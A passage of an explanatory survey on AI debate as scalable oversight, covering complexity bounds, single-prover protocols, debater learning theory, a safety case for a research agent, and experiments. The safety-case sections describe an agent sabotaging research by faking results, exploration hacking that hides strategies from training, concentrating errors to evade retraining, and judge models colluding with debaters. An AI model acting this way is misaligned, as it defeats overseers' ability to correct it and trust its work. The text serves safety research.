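Bob can ignore any set that contains a smaller sensitive set. *Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties* uses this shortcut to compute the related measure that counts only non-overlapping blocks. Even with the shortcut, the majority vote with 66 supportive papers leaves about 2.5 × 10^15 sets.

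A standard way to solve such a program is to start with only a few of the sets. Bob finds the best weights for those, looks for another set that could overturn the conclusion but weighs less than 1, adds it, and repeats. Finding that set is the difficult step. If all the weights are equal, he is looking for the fewest changes that would flip the output.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that the difficulty of that problem depends on the rule. The problem takes linear time for a flow chart that never checks the same input twice on one path, and polynomial time for a weighted vote. For a neural network with several layers, it is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. Bob also has to handle unequal weights. The flow chart method still works, but for a weighted vote he faces a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to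 solve exactly but easy to approximate.

No fast method for finding sensitive blocks works for every rule unless P equals NP. Suppose the rule is a long logical formula, and Alice's answers make it false. To find out whether a sensitive block exists, Bob has to determine whether other answers would make the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem.

Li and colleagues call Bob's strategy efficiently computable but don't give a running time for the linear program. They assume the rule is simple and everyone agrees on it beforehand, so designers could choose rules whose weights they already know how to calculate. Bob also doesn't need the best possible weights, because the proof works for any weights that satisfy the dual's constraints and total at most ρ.

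If Bob objects that a split is too sensitive, he can prove it with a short list of blocks and weights, because a linear program of this kind always has a best solution that uses at most q blocks. The judge can apply the rule to each listed block and add up the weights, so a dishonest Bob can't reject a robust argument by exaggerating its sensitivity.

### Three ways to check an argument

Doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues all avoid obfuscated arguments, but they divide the work differently. In the table, T is the number of steps in a written argument.

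| | Writing everything out (2023) | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity-based debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | Those with an argument short enough to write out | Those with a stable argument whose subclaims Alice can answer | Those with a stable argument whose subclaims Alice can answer |
| Honest Alice's cost | O(T log T) | One strategy that can answer any subclaim | d splits and dq answers per run |
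| Honest Bob's cost | O(T log T) | O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), with calls to Alice | One linear program per split |
| Human judgements | A constant number | One per debate | One per run, for about ρ^d log n runs |
| Permitted opponent | Unlimited | Any Bob; any Alice in A | Unlimited |
| When the guarantee holds | On every question | On average | On every question |
| Honest play | Best against any opponent | Bob has to adapt to Alice | Best against any opponent |

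Stability and bounded fractional block sensitivity are the same condition, so the two recursive protocols cover the same problems, but they can need very different amounts of compute. In an earlier example with five subclaims per split, ten splits and ρ = 2, the bound on Bob's circuit in prover-estimator debate was about 7 × 10^20 gates. In the new protocol, 4,714 runs expose a lie with probability 99%. Alice answers about 236,000 subclaims in total, while the full tree has about 9.8 million claims at the bottom. Each of Bob's linear programs has at most 31 blocks.

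This saving also depends on the argument's size. If the argument splits only three times, into five subclaims each time, the same certainty takes 35 runs and 525 answers. The bottom level has just 125 claims, so checking them all would be easier.

For a fixed error rate, the prover-estimator bound for Bob grows like ρ^(2d) as arguments get deeper, while the number of runs in the new protocol grows like ρ^d. However, the first figure is only an upper limit.

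Writing everything out takes far fewer human judgements. In the example with 99 papers, Alice would have to write down all 970,299 bottom-level claims, but a person would check only one. Li and colleagues note that their recursive arguments could use this method with a single question for the judge, but the debaters' work would grow as q^d, which they consider infeasible in most cases.

A small change would reduce the human work in the new protocol too. Bob can predict human judgements in this model, so he could play all 268 runs with Alice and show the judge only one where he thinks her final answer is wrong. A person would then answer one question, but Bob would still have to make the other predictions himself.

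In prover-estimator debate, Bob's estimates only have to be right on average. In the new protocol, he tests Alice's argument for the particular question, so in every run a false answer has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of losing, even if Bob couldn't have predicted that it was false.

Bob's choices also depend only on the split and the answers he sees, so he doesn't have to learn how a particular Alice behaves on other questions, and he can use the same strategy as she changes during training. However, a single debate still provides a weak training signal. In the example with 99 papers, a liar may win only 1.7 percentage points less often than an honest Alice. Prover-estimator debate has a similar weakness, because its gap between honest and dishonest rewards is also about 1/ρ^d.

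### Why Bob can't check much less

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can use far fewer judgements. They combine Bob and the judge into a single checker who sees the whole tree and can talk to Alice without limit. The checker can ask the human oracle at most m questions, choosing each one after hearing the previous answer.

Suppose that every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ at the true answers. The theorem states that, for any such checker, there is another set of human judgements that reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. A checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases must change that probability by at least 1 − 2ε. Therefore

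m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

In the papers example, a checker needs at least 58 questions to be right 99% of the time. The protocol reaches that accuracy with 268 questions.

In the proof, an adversary hides errors where the checker is unlikely to look. The main claim starts out true, with 66 of the 99 subclaims true at every split. The adversary picks 17 of the 66 true subclaims at the top, then does the same below each pick for two more levels, which selects 17³ = 4,913 claims at the bottom. If people judged them all false instead of true, the main claim would become false.

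If the adversary chooses at random, each bottom-level claim has at most a 1 in 58.5 chance of being in the selection. A checker who asks m questions therefore finds a false claim with probability at most m/58.5, averaged over the adversary's choices, so at least one selection keeps the probability that low. When the checker finds no false claim, the answers and everything Alice says are exactly what they would have been if the main claim were true, so talking to her doesn't help.

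For other rules, the adversary chooses blocks with probabilities proportional to the weights w(B). Each subclaim then has at most a 1/ρ chance of being in the chosen block, and these chances multiply from one split to the next. Li and colleagues point out that the work of Gilmer and colleagues on functions nested inside one another already implies a bound of the same size. The new proof applies the bound to a checker in a debate.

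The theorem requires every bottom-level claim to lead to a different question. If a conclusion depends on 99 subclaims that all lead to the same question, one answer settles it, even though the rule has a sensitivity of 99. The bound also applies only to a particular tree, and Alice may know a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion.

The theorem also treats human judgement as a black box. The adversary can change any 4,913 answers without affecting the rest, so the checker learns nothing about one paper by checking another. In practice, Bob may know that papers from the same laboratory often share a mistake, and he could check those first. The bound counts each judgement Bob predicts as a separate question, and it doesn't cover a Bob who can recognise where an error is likely to be without checking claims one at a time. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better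 by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or by relaxing the black-box assumption.

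## 2025–2026: Treating the judge as a black box, and doing without the second debater

The lower bound of Li and colleagues and the main theoretical argument for having a second debater both depend on treating human judgement as a black box. If the judge were a program whose code everyone could read, one untrusted debater could convince it of any true PSPACE claim, and adding a second would not let it verify any more claims.

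A theorem **relativises** if it stays true when every participant can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle answers. The 2018 theorem relativises because its proof works the same way whether the judge runs a program or asks a person.

### Why a single debater needs the judge's formula

Suppose Alice has to convince a judge that three of the four combinations of true and false values for x and y make the formula "x or y" true. The judge could check all four, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations.

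The proof of IP = PSPACE, the theorem about a single prover, starts by turning the formula into a polynomial. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The polynomial agrees with the formula when x and y are 0 or 1, but it is also defined for other numbers, such as 37. The arithmetic below keeps only remainders on division by 101.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that the count is 4.

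1. She must give the total over both values of y as a straight-line formula in x. The true formula is x + 1, which gives 1 + 2 = 3. To match her claim she gives 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4.
2. The judge picks a random x, say 37. Alice's formula gives 75, while the true value is 38.
3. She must now give the polynomial at x = 37 as a formula in y. The true formula is 37 − 36y. She gives 37 + y, because 37 + 38 = 75.
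4. The judge picks a random y, say 58. Alice's formula gives 95. The judge puts 37 and 58 into x + y − xy, gets 70, and rejects her claim.

Two different straight lines meet at most once, so each random choice lets Alice get away with a false claim with probability at most 1 in 101. A larger prime makes this probability negligible. With 100 variables, the protocol takes 100 rounds, but the judge still evaluates the polynomial only once. The full proof handles "there is" and "for all" in a similar way, with extra steps that keep the polynomials simple.

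Now suppose x and y record whether a contract includes each of two optional clauses, and the question is how many of the four versions a person would sign. A person can read any of the four, but no version of the contract corresponds to x = 37 and y = 58. The polynomial still has a value at that point, which is a weighted sum of all four answers. With 100 optional clauses, the sum would include about 10^30 answers. Alice could calculate it if she had unlimited computation, but the judge could not check her figure.

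### What one debater cannot prove

A proof that avoided polynomials would not solve the problem for every oracle. Suppose the task is to decide whether people would answer "yes" to an odd number of the 2^100 possible 100-bit questions. A program with little memory can do this by going through them one at a time.

If an honest Alice could convince a judge that the number is odd, a dishonest Alice could convince the judge that it is odd when it is even. If the number is odd and one randomly chosen answer is changed, the number becomes even, but a judge who asks a million questions has only about a 1 in 10^24 chance of asking the one whose answer changed. If the judge doesn't ask it, Alice can repeat exactly what she would have said before.

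Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that IP and PSPACE differ even for a random oracle, as *Oracle Separations for RPH* (2025) recounts. Under the PCP theorem, anyone with a checkable solution can encode it so that reading three randomly chosen bits is a meaningful test. This theorem also fails when black boxes are involved, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who cite a 1994 paper by Fortnow.

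Bob makes checking efficient again because he knows which answer changed. If Alice has to say "odd" or "even" for each half of the list, the 2018 halving protocol reaches that answer in 100 splits, and the judge asks a person one question.

### The case for requiring relativisation

In 2025 UK AISI's alignment team concluded that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team's reason is the obstacle in the contract example. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the team's conclusion, then looks for ways around it.

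Results that don't relativise have counterparts that do, but the counterparts need provers who compete.

| Problems the judge can decide | When everyone can read the judge's program | When the judge is a black box |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP | Two isolated provers who cooperate | Two competing debaters, with questions to separate copies |
| RE, the problems in which a computer eventually confirms every "yes" | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing debaters who can point into records of any length |

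A reader asked whether a dishonest debater could keep the judge working forever in the last of these protocols. Irving replied that the judge's work is bounded by a fixed polynomial, and that a dishonest debater can't force an honest one to do much more work than an honest exchange would require. But the debaters' preparation has no limit, so the honest debater's total compute has no limit either.

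The team offered its rule as a heuristic. It does not apply when a program can do the judging, and an exception would be welcome, since techniques that fail to relativise are often more powerful. A protocol can also relativise without being useful. An oracle can represent human intuition that nobody can explain, but not the limits of a machine's intuition. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models those limits with a second oracle.

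The negative theorems also have limited implications for human judges, because they show only that no single-prover method works for every oracle. *Oracle Separations for RPH* notes that random oracles all look alike, so a result about them covers only one kind of oracle. Human answers are far from random. Someone who finds a clause clear, for example, will probably find a near-copy clear too. A protocol with only one debater might therefore work if it relies on a regularity like this.

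### Two conditions that make Bob unnecessary

Chen and colleagues, whose work UK AISI's Alignment Project supported, object that debate needs two systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. Doubly-efficient debate does not require equal abilities, because the honest debater can beat an opponent with unlimited computation. It does still require an honest debater, because if both debaters defend the same lie, the judge hears nothing against it. In a single-prover protocol, the judge should reject a dishonest Alice's claim even without help from another system.

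Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that this can't work for every computation. Their proof uses a computation whose result depends on every answer, much like the odd-or-even question. Chen and colleagues cite this proof and therefore prove their theorems under either of two conditions.

**The result is robust.** A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. Suppose a program reports whether most of a million public comments are supportive, and only 480,000 of them are. To claim a majority, Alice has to falsify at least 20,001 answers, or just over 2%. A judge who checks 100 answers at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one false answer.

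Spot checks are useless if Alice can make up the list as the judge goes through it, or if her result doesn't follow from the list. The simplest protocol for robust computations deals with both problems.

1. Alice runs the program, records every question and answer, and sends the judge a hash of the whole record, which commits her to it.
2. She proves that she has a record which matches the hash and from which the program reaches her result. For this she uses a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992.
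3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. Alice reveals them with evidence that they match the hash, and the judge puts the same questions to people.

Step 2 can use the older theory because the program no longer contains a black box once Alice has written in the answers. Only the answers need human checking, and robustness lets the judge check just a sample of them.

The hash protects the judge only from a liar who runs in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues also give two protocols that work against liars with unlimited computing power. These protocols use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the judge reads a few entries of a long record and rejects the record if it is far from every acceptable one.

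This is harder when some questions depend on earlier answers. A reviewer might first ask which clauses limit liability and then ask about those clauses. Checking the second set of questions shows only that they follow from some record close to the true first answers. There may be many such records, and Alice could choose whichever suits her. So she must first send a checksum for each level of questions, which leaves at most one nearby record that matches its checksum.

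**The oracle is a low-degree polynomial.** Here the computation can be fragile, but the judge must be able to query the oracle's polynomial at any point. *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) describes an earlier proof by Aaronson and Wigderson that one prover can again handle PSPACE if the judge has this access.

Suppose the oracle squares numbers, and the program queries it on 3 and then 5. Alice encodes the queries as G(z) = 2z + 1, which gives 3 at z = 1 and 5 at z = 2. An honest Alice would encode the answers as F(z) = (2z + 1)². To pretend that 5 squared is 24, Alice instead uses F(z) = 15z − 6, which gives 9 and 24. She commits to G and this false F, and proves that the program reaches her result with those queries and answers.

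The judge then picks a random z, say 40, and again keeps only remainders after division by 101. Alice's polynomials give G(40) = 81 and F(40) = 89. The judge asks the oracle to square 81, gets 97 instead of 89, and rejects her claim. The false F agrees with the true one at only two of the 101 points, so one question is nearly always enough to expose the error.

### What the protocols cost

The judge can also do without the hash if Alice doesn't remember earlier questions, because a dishonest Alice then cannot adapt her answers to them. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for robust computations, uses this idea. The judge saves Alice's state after she computes her record and restores it before each question. Cross-examination relied on saved copies in the same way in 2020, but here the judge asks the questions and there is no Bob. The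 guarantee fails if Alice can store notes somewhere the judge does not reset.

In the table, S is the number of gates in the circuit, ℓ the number of oracle questions, D the length of the longest chain of gates, and d the number of levels of questions. The entries leave out logarithmic factors, security parameters and question length.

| | Robust, no cryptography | Robust, with a hash | Low-degree oracle | Robust, with rewinding |
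|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Alice's time | Polynomial in S | Polynomial in S | Polynomial in S | About S + 1/ε |
| Permitted liar | Unlimited | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Unlimited, without outside memory |
| Oracle questions from the judge | About d/ε | About 1/ε | 1 | About 1/ε |
| Judge's computing time | About d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | About n + 1/ε | About n | About n + 1/ε, after reading the circuit once |

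In the first column, the judge can reduce computing time by using more human work. A computation that is 2%-robust is also 0.1%-robust. For a million questions, using the lower figure cuts εℓ from 20,000 to 1,000, but the judge must ask people about 20 times as many questions.

Guan and colleagues tested rewinding on a task modelled on the 2018 digit experiment. The oracle was the same kind of six-pixel classifier, and the circuit took a majority vote over many random views of an image. As the number of views rose from 256 to 67 million, the judge's median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80. From about seven million views, the judge used less computing time than running the whole circuit would take, and at 67 million it used an eighth as much. Alice took about 60 times as long as running the circuit directly.

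So few questions were enough because the votes were lopsided. The experiment's error rate was 2^−40, and 76 random checks have that small a chance of missing every false answer only if at least about 30% of the answers are false. A close vote would have required many more questions. The oracle was a program that always gave the same answer to the same question, so the experiment did not test the protocol on human judgement.

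### A circuit fixed in advance

All of these protocols need a complete description of the computation before Alice begins. Chen and colleagues also require the circuit to have a short description, so that the judge doesn't have to read every gate. Guan and colleagues allow any circuit, but the judge has to read it once, which is worthwhile if the same circuit will process many inputs.

This suits a fixed procedure, such as counting supportive comments, but not the social science project that Li and colleagues discuss, where Alice chooses her subclaims as the debate proceeds and only the rule for combining them is fixed. Li and colleagues therefore call the two frameworks incomparable. They also point out that robustness is a special case of their sensitivity condition, in which the checker gives every answer the same weight. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that people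 can't describe as a procedure at all.

### Which condition could human judgement meet?

The low-degree condition has the same problem as the two optional clauses. If each bit of a question has its own variable, any yes-or-no function of m bits matches a polynomial of degree at most m. Some such polynomial therefore matches human judgement, but people can't give its value at points that don't correspond to questions.

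Chen and colleagues suggest a database as an example, which fits the condition better. Someone trustworthy who holds every entry can calculate the polynomial's value at a new point. Doing the same for human answers to 10,000-bit questions would need 2^10,000 judgements.

The formal definition is stricter than this example because it encodes a whole question as one number. A non-constant polynomial of degree k in one variable takes any given value at most k times, so the definition, taken literally, excludes every yes-or-no oracle whose answers vary, once questions are long enough. Giving each bit of the question its own variable, as in the database example, avoids the problem.

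Robustness is a more plausible condition. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so a conclusion doesn't mean much if changing a few answers would reverse it. However, their definition requires robustness on every input, and a majority vote fails this requirement on inputs that are close to a tie. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input in question.

A tolerance of 2% also covers only errors that affect up to 2% of the answers, but a bias that most people share could affect many more. Irving (2025) discussed such biases in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, and a reader, Wei Dai, asked in response how anyone would decide what share of errors to allow for.

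As in the earlier protocols with fixed answers, an honest Alice can also lose because of a single wrong prediction. She can lose the same way on questions where people disagree, since the theorems assume that each question has one fixed answer.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps less than it might seem. For example, the earlier contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its passages are sound. If one person judges each passage, a single changed answer can reverse the result, so the judge has to check nearly all 1,000.

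If 101 people judge each passage, changing 51 answers on one passage can still reverse the result. Those 51 are 0.05% of the 101,000 answers, and the protocol with a hash would need about 4,000 questions. That is far fewer than 101,000, but four times as many as asking one person about each of the 1,000 passages. Asking more people about each passage doesn't reduce the number of questions, because a liar still only has to falsify about half the answers on one passage. Doubly-efficient debate needs one question if people's answers are fixed, because Bob can point to the flawed passage. Chen and colleagues list a formal account of redundancy as an open problem.

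## 2023–2026: Whether trained debaters find the honest strategy

The theorems about debate show that an honest strategy can win and how much computation it takes to run. Developers would have to find that strategy by training, and the proofs give them little help. In prover-estimator debate, for example, the proof uses true answers that Bob, the estimator, wouldn't have in practice.

Training may take many debates before the rewards favour honesty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a plain recursive debate in which one of q subclaims is false at each of d splits and Bob picks a subclaim at random. On average, he reaches the flaw once in q^d debates, or once in about 10 million for five subclaims and ten splits. In prover-estimator debate, they expect a useful training signal after about ρ^d debates, which is about 1,000 if ρ is 2 and d is still ten. If the rewards also vary widely from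 one debate to the next, telling two average rewards apart takes roughly the square of that number, or about a million debates.

### Choosing among 10^301 messages

Game theorists often measure learning by regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single move every time. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret falls towards zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy.

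The usual learning methods keep a score for every possible move. This is impossible in a debate, because there are around 10^301 possible messages of just 1,000 bits, or about 20 words. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the learner an oracle, which stands for an AI model. The oracle takes everything the opponent has played so far and returns the best reply to it.

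Earlier work had proved that even with an exact oracle, an efficient learner with N possible moves may have a regret of about √N, which here is about 10^150. But if the oracle adds random noise to each move's score before choosing the best one, an algorithm that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2005 reduces the regret after T games to about √(T ln N). For a million games with 1,000-bit messages, that is about 0.03 per game, where a player can win at most 1.

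Chen and colleagues' own algorithm also limits a second kind of regret, which matters in games that aren't zero-sum. Debate is zero-sum, so the 2005 algorithm is enough. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025), by Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, also uses an oracle to learn efficiently in very large games.

These methods count each question to the oracle as a single step. In the factoring debate, Bob's best reply is to name the interval that contains the factor, so the oracle would have to factor the number. The result shows how to learn from best replies, but an honest Bob may not have enough compute to find them.

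Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of noise on GPT-3.5, without training it. Two copies debated 100 multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY data set, and a third copy judged the debates without seeing the passages. The researchers altered the scores that the debaters saw, made the debaters choose their words more randomly, or did both. When they did both, the judge picked the right answer more often than without noise (p = 0.045), but this result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three noise conditions.

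### Learning what a judge will accept

In those models, the debaters never have to learn how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make learning this the main problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They argue that AI systems will probably surpass people by learning more about the world, but are unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. For example, they suggest that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to solve an NP-hard problem because it has learned which cases occur in nature.

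In their model, the debaters face a series of questions. Each round goes as follows.

1. Alice predicts "yes" or "no".
2. Alice and Bob exchange a fixed number of arguments.
3. The judge announces a verdict.

The debaters never see the correct answers. They know a list of possible judges but not which one they have. Each judge has its own correct answers, which are the verdicts it would reach if both sides argued perfectly. The debaters make a mistake whenever Alice's prediction differs from their actual judge's correct answer.

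Suppose first that Alice and Bob cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible. An adversary chooses the questions and the verdicts, as long as at least one judge on the list could have given all those verdicts. At the end, the adversary names whichever of the remaining judges gives the debaters the most mistakes. The **debate learning dimension** is the largest number of mistakes that the adversary can force:

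DLdim = sup over T, min over q in T, max over h consistent with q, of m(h, q).

Here T is a tree that gives the adversary's response to everything the debaters might do, q is one path through it, h is a possible set of correct answers, and m(h, q) is the number of Alice's predictions on that path that disagree with h. Lechner and colleagues prove that this number is exactly the best guarantee available to cooperating debaters who don't use randomness. The strategy that achieves it involves considering every way the debates could continue, and the theorem doesn't limit how much computation this takes.

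### When opponents learn more slowly than partners

Adversarial debaters can do worse. In one example, the same question comes up every round, and Alice has a strong argument and a weak one. The judge gives the right verdict whenever she uses the strong argument, whatever Bob says, and adopts Bob's answer whenever she uses the weak one. Alice doesn't know which argument is which, so she starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only when she loses.

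If Bob always contradicts her, she loses 1.5 times on average before she finds the right answer and the strong argument. If Bob always agrees with her, she can keep winning with the wrong answer and the weak argument. She starts with that combination one time in four, so on average at least a quarter of her predictions are wrong.

If Bob's goal is to limit his losses in the worst case, an agreeable Bob still counts as optimal, because every Bob loses every round against an Alice who has the right answer and an unbeatable argument. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses Bob could have avoided, which they call regret. They prove that the number of Alice's wrong predictions can't exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets. This is because she makes no mistake when she has the right answer and an unbeatable argument, and in every other round exactly one debater has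 an avoidable loss.

Minimising regret doesn't always work either. In a second example, one question comes up repeatedly, and the judge always answers it correctly. The correct answer to every other question is "no", but the judge says "no" only if Alice correctly guesses which of two arguments to use or Bob concedes. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they learn the repeated question's answer from the first verdict on it. If Alice minimises her worst-case regret, she may keep guessing at that question and get it wrong half the time. Guessing doesn't make her worst case worse, because she would lose half her rounds anyway if every question were new.

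Both examples depend on measuring debaters by their worst case, but training rewards them for results against the opponents they meet. If the agreeable Bob tried disagreeing, he would start to win, and if Alice remembered the first verdict on the repeated question, she would stop losing on it. The examples therefore don't show that ordinary adversarial training would fail.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that training debaters to cooperate might be promising. However, developers couldn't directly reward the pair for accuracy on questions whose answers nobody knows. They would need another way to train both debaters to aim for the right answer, which is the problem debate was meant to solve.

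### Ten wrong verdicts in a thousand rounds

So far, the judge has always applied its own standard correctly. Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge who gives up to k wrong verdicts.

Suppose the same question comes up every round and there are 100 possible arguments. Exactly one of them convinces the judge if the answer is "yes", and none does if it is "no". Alice and Bob can each try one argument per round, so they know the answer after 50 rounds. If Alice alternates between "yes" and "no" until then, she makes 25 mistakes.

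If the judge may wrongly reject the winning argument up to ten times, the debaters have to try each argument 11 times to be sure that none works. Lechner and colleagues' proof shows that if "yes" and "no" are equally likely, any strategy makes at least about 250 mistakes on average over 1,000 rounds, a 25% error rate, even though the judge is wrong in at most 1% of the rounds.

More generally, for any dimension d there is a list of judges for which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each prediction, k wrong answers cause only about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly.

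A randomised strategy makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. It runs 4k copies of the learner that works best when the judge is reliable, and uses their majority prediction. One randomly chosen copy conducts the debate, and only that copy receives the verdict. Each wrong verdict can therefore affect only one copy, which leaves at least 3k copies unaffected.

### Predicting human judgement

Most protocols in the complexity literature avoid this learning problem by assuming that the debaters already know what people would say. This assumption is demanding in the example of the million public comments, where an honest Alice can lose the debate because of one wrong prediction. To be 95% confident that a model is wrong less than once in a million predictions, its developers would need to check it against about 3 million human verdicts and find no errors. That is three times the work of having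 people read all the comments, although developers could spread this work over many debates.

Training may also use a model that simulates human judgement to decide who wins, as in the safety case of Buhl and colleagues. The model's verdicts can differ from what people would say, and people can be wrong about the truth, so the safety case needs a limit on both kinds of error. The model might also misrepresent people deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether it is capable of such deception, but are unsure whether this would work for a model capable enough to be a useful judge.

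Random errors should average out over training, but errors that most people share will not. In the earlier example with three levels of 99 papers, reversing 4,913 bottom-level judgements, only 0.5% of the total, was enough to make a true claim false. If people share a bias that affects exactly those judgements, a debater who predicts their answers can win every run by calling the true claim false. More runs won't expose the error, because people make the same mistake each time. More computation won't help the honest debater either, because the judge decides the outcome.

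Irving points out that such a bias could make debate unsafe even if training worked perfectly, because the full computation, with people answering every question, would be unsafe too. For example, people tend to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work, and many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise automated safety research.

In principle, designers can make the full computation more robust by choosing when to consult people, how to train them and whether to hear counterarguments. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, but developers would still need some way to identify those questions.

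Experiments with human judges may give too favourable a picture. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple methods of supervising AI were effective. They concluded that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. They say this advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

Different pieces of evidence can also share errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate may fail on hard-to-supervise research because it has no good way to combine such correlated evidence. Prover-estimator debate can't check whether pieces of evidence are independent.

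### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers send a question to an isolated data centre, where the agent works for about 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and returns a report. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

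The argument has four parts, and theorems about debate can support only the first two.

| Claim | What a debate theorem could establish | What else developers would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to debate well | Efficient strategies exist that are close to an equilibrium | Training has found such strategies |
| Good debaters give mostly correct answers | The debate gives nearly the same answers as full human checking | Full checking would give true answers, even with small changes |
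| The agent stays honest in use | Nothing | Frequent retraining keeps the error rate low |
| A few errors can't cause a disaster | Nothing | Sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can get away with |

Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind, before the protocol's theorem was corrected. They require that Bob need only a polynomial factor more computation than Alice. The corrected bound can meet this requirement, but the polynomial may be very large. The sketch should also work with other protocols, so developers could use one whose honest strategy needs less computation.

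Buhl and colleagues' evidence that training can find such a strategy is that fast algorithms exist for games small enough to list every strategy in a table. They call this evidence weak because debate has too many strategies to list. They also worry that a model might need enormous trees of arguments to defend its intuitions step by step.

A further obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, Bob might never use a certain good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Rewards would then stop improving even though better play was possible. One proposed check is to let a trusted model choose the best of many attempts, which gives a lower bound on what more training should achieve. Another is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further to see whether her reward falls. Buhl and colleagues don't know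 how to get a reliable guarantee and call this a major gap.

Word games like the one about the iceberg could also return, because prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose them. Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol can combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

Even a low error rate may not prevent sabotage. If the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and errs in 0.1% of them, it makes ten errors in an average run. But it could have the same error rate by making no errors in 99 runs and 1,000 in the hundredth. The sketch relies on retraining the agent while it works to keep it from concentrating its errors like this, and on resetting the data centre so that errors can't build up across runs. Copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating.

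Retraining is useful only if it happens quickly. Suppose one decision can do at most R units of damage, the agent makes k decisions between updates and T in total, and debate leaves an error rate of ε′. The sketch bounds the total damage, up to a constant factor, by Rk√T + Rε′T. With k = 100, a million decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, the first term, which comes from the delay between updates, is 100,000R, and the second, which comes from the errors that debate misses, is 1,000R.

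Buhl and colleagues don't think developers can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises such safety cases for a different reason, arguing that alignment researchers tend to use them to justify a system after building it, while in established safety engineering a safety case guides decisions about hazards throughout a system's life.

### Experiments with language models

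The safety case calls for experiments on whether training reaches an equilibrium, whether honest arguments are stable and whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that most earlier experiments used QuALITY and shallow debates. Debate had helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when they had little or no such advantage. Hiding a passage from the judge tests whether debaters report it honestly, but gives little evidence about flaws that neither debater can find.

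*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, one of these early projects, does bear on the honest side's computation. It describes training versions of Claude 2 to argue for either of two answers to QuALITY questions. The researchers gave some debaters more computation by having them write up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that most convinced a judge model. They rated the debaters by their wins and losses, as in chess, and found that both training and extra attempts made them more persuasive.

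The judge also improved with training. On 500 new questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge shown no arguments stayed at about 67%. Both debaters were equally strong in these debates. When one debater was stronger, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which side that was, and training the judge reduced this effect but did not remove it. An honest debater with much less computation than its opponent could therefore be at a serious disadvantage, even when both can read the text that contains the evidence.

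The experiment doesn't show how much computation the honest debater needs. The debaters wrote their arguments without seeing each other's, so neither could look for flaws in the other's. When both debaters became stronger together, the judge's accuracy showed no strong trend.

Guan and Hou's 2026 experiment used prover-estimator debate itself, but with equal-sized models and no deliberate obfuscation, so it couldn't measure the effect of unequal computation. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still describe the central empirical question as building their protocol's main features into experiments with language models. To measure how much computation the honest debater needs, such an experiment would have to vary how much Bob can use to answer Alice while letting her hide flaws.
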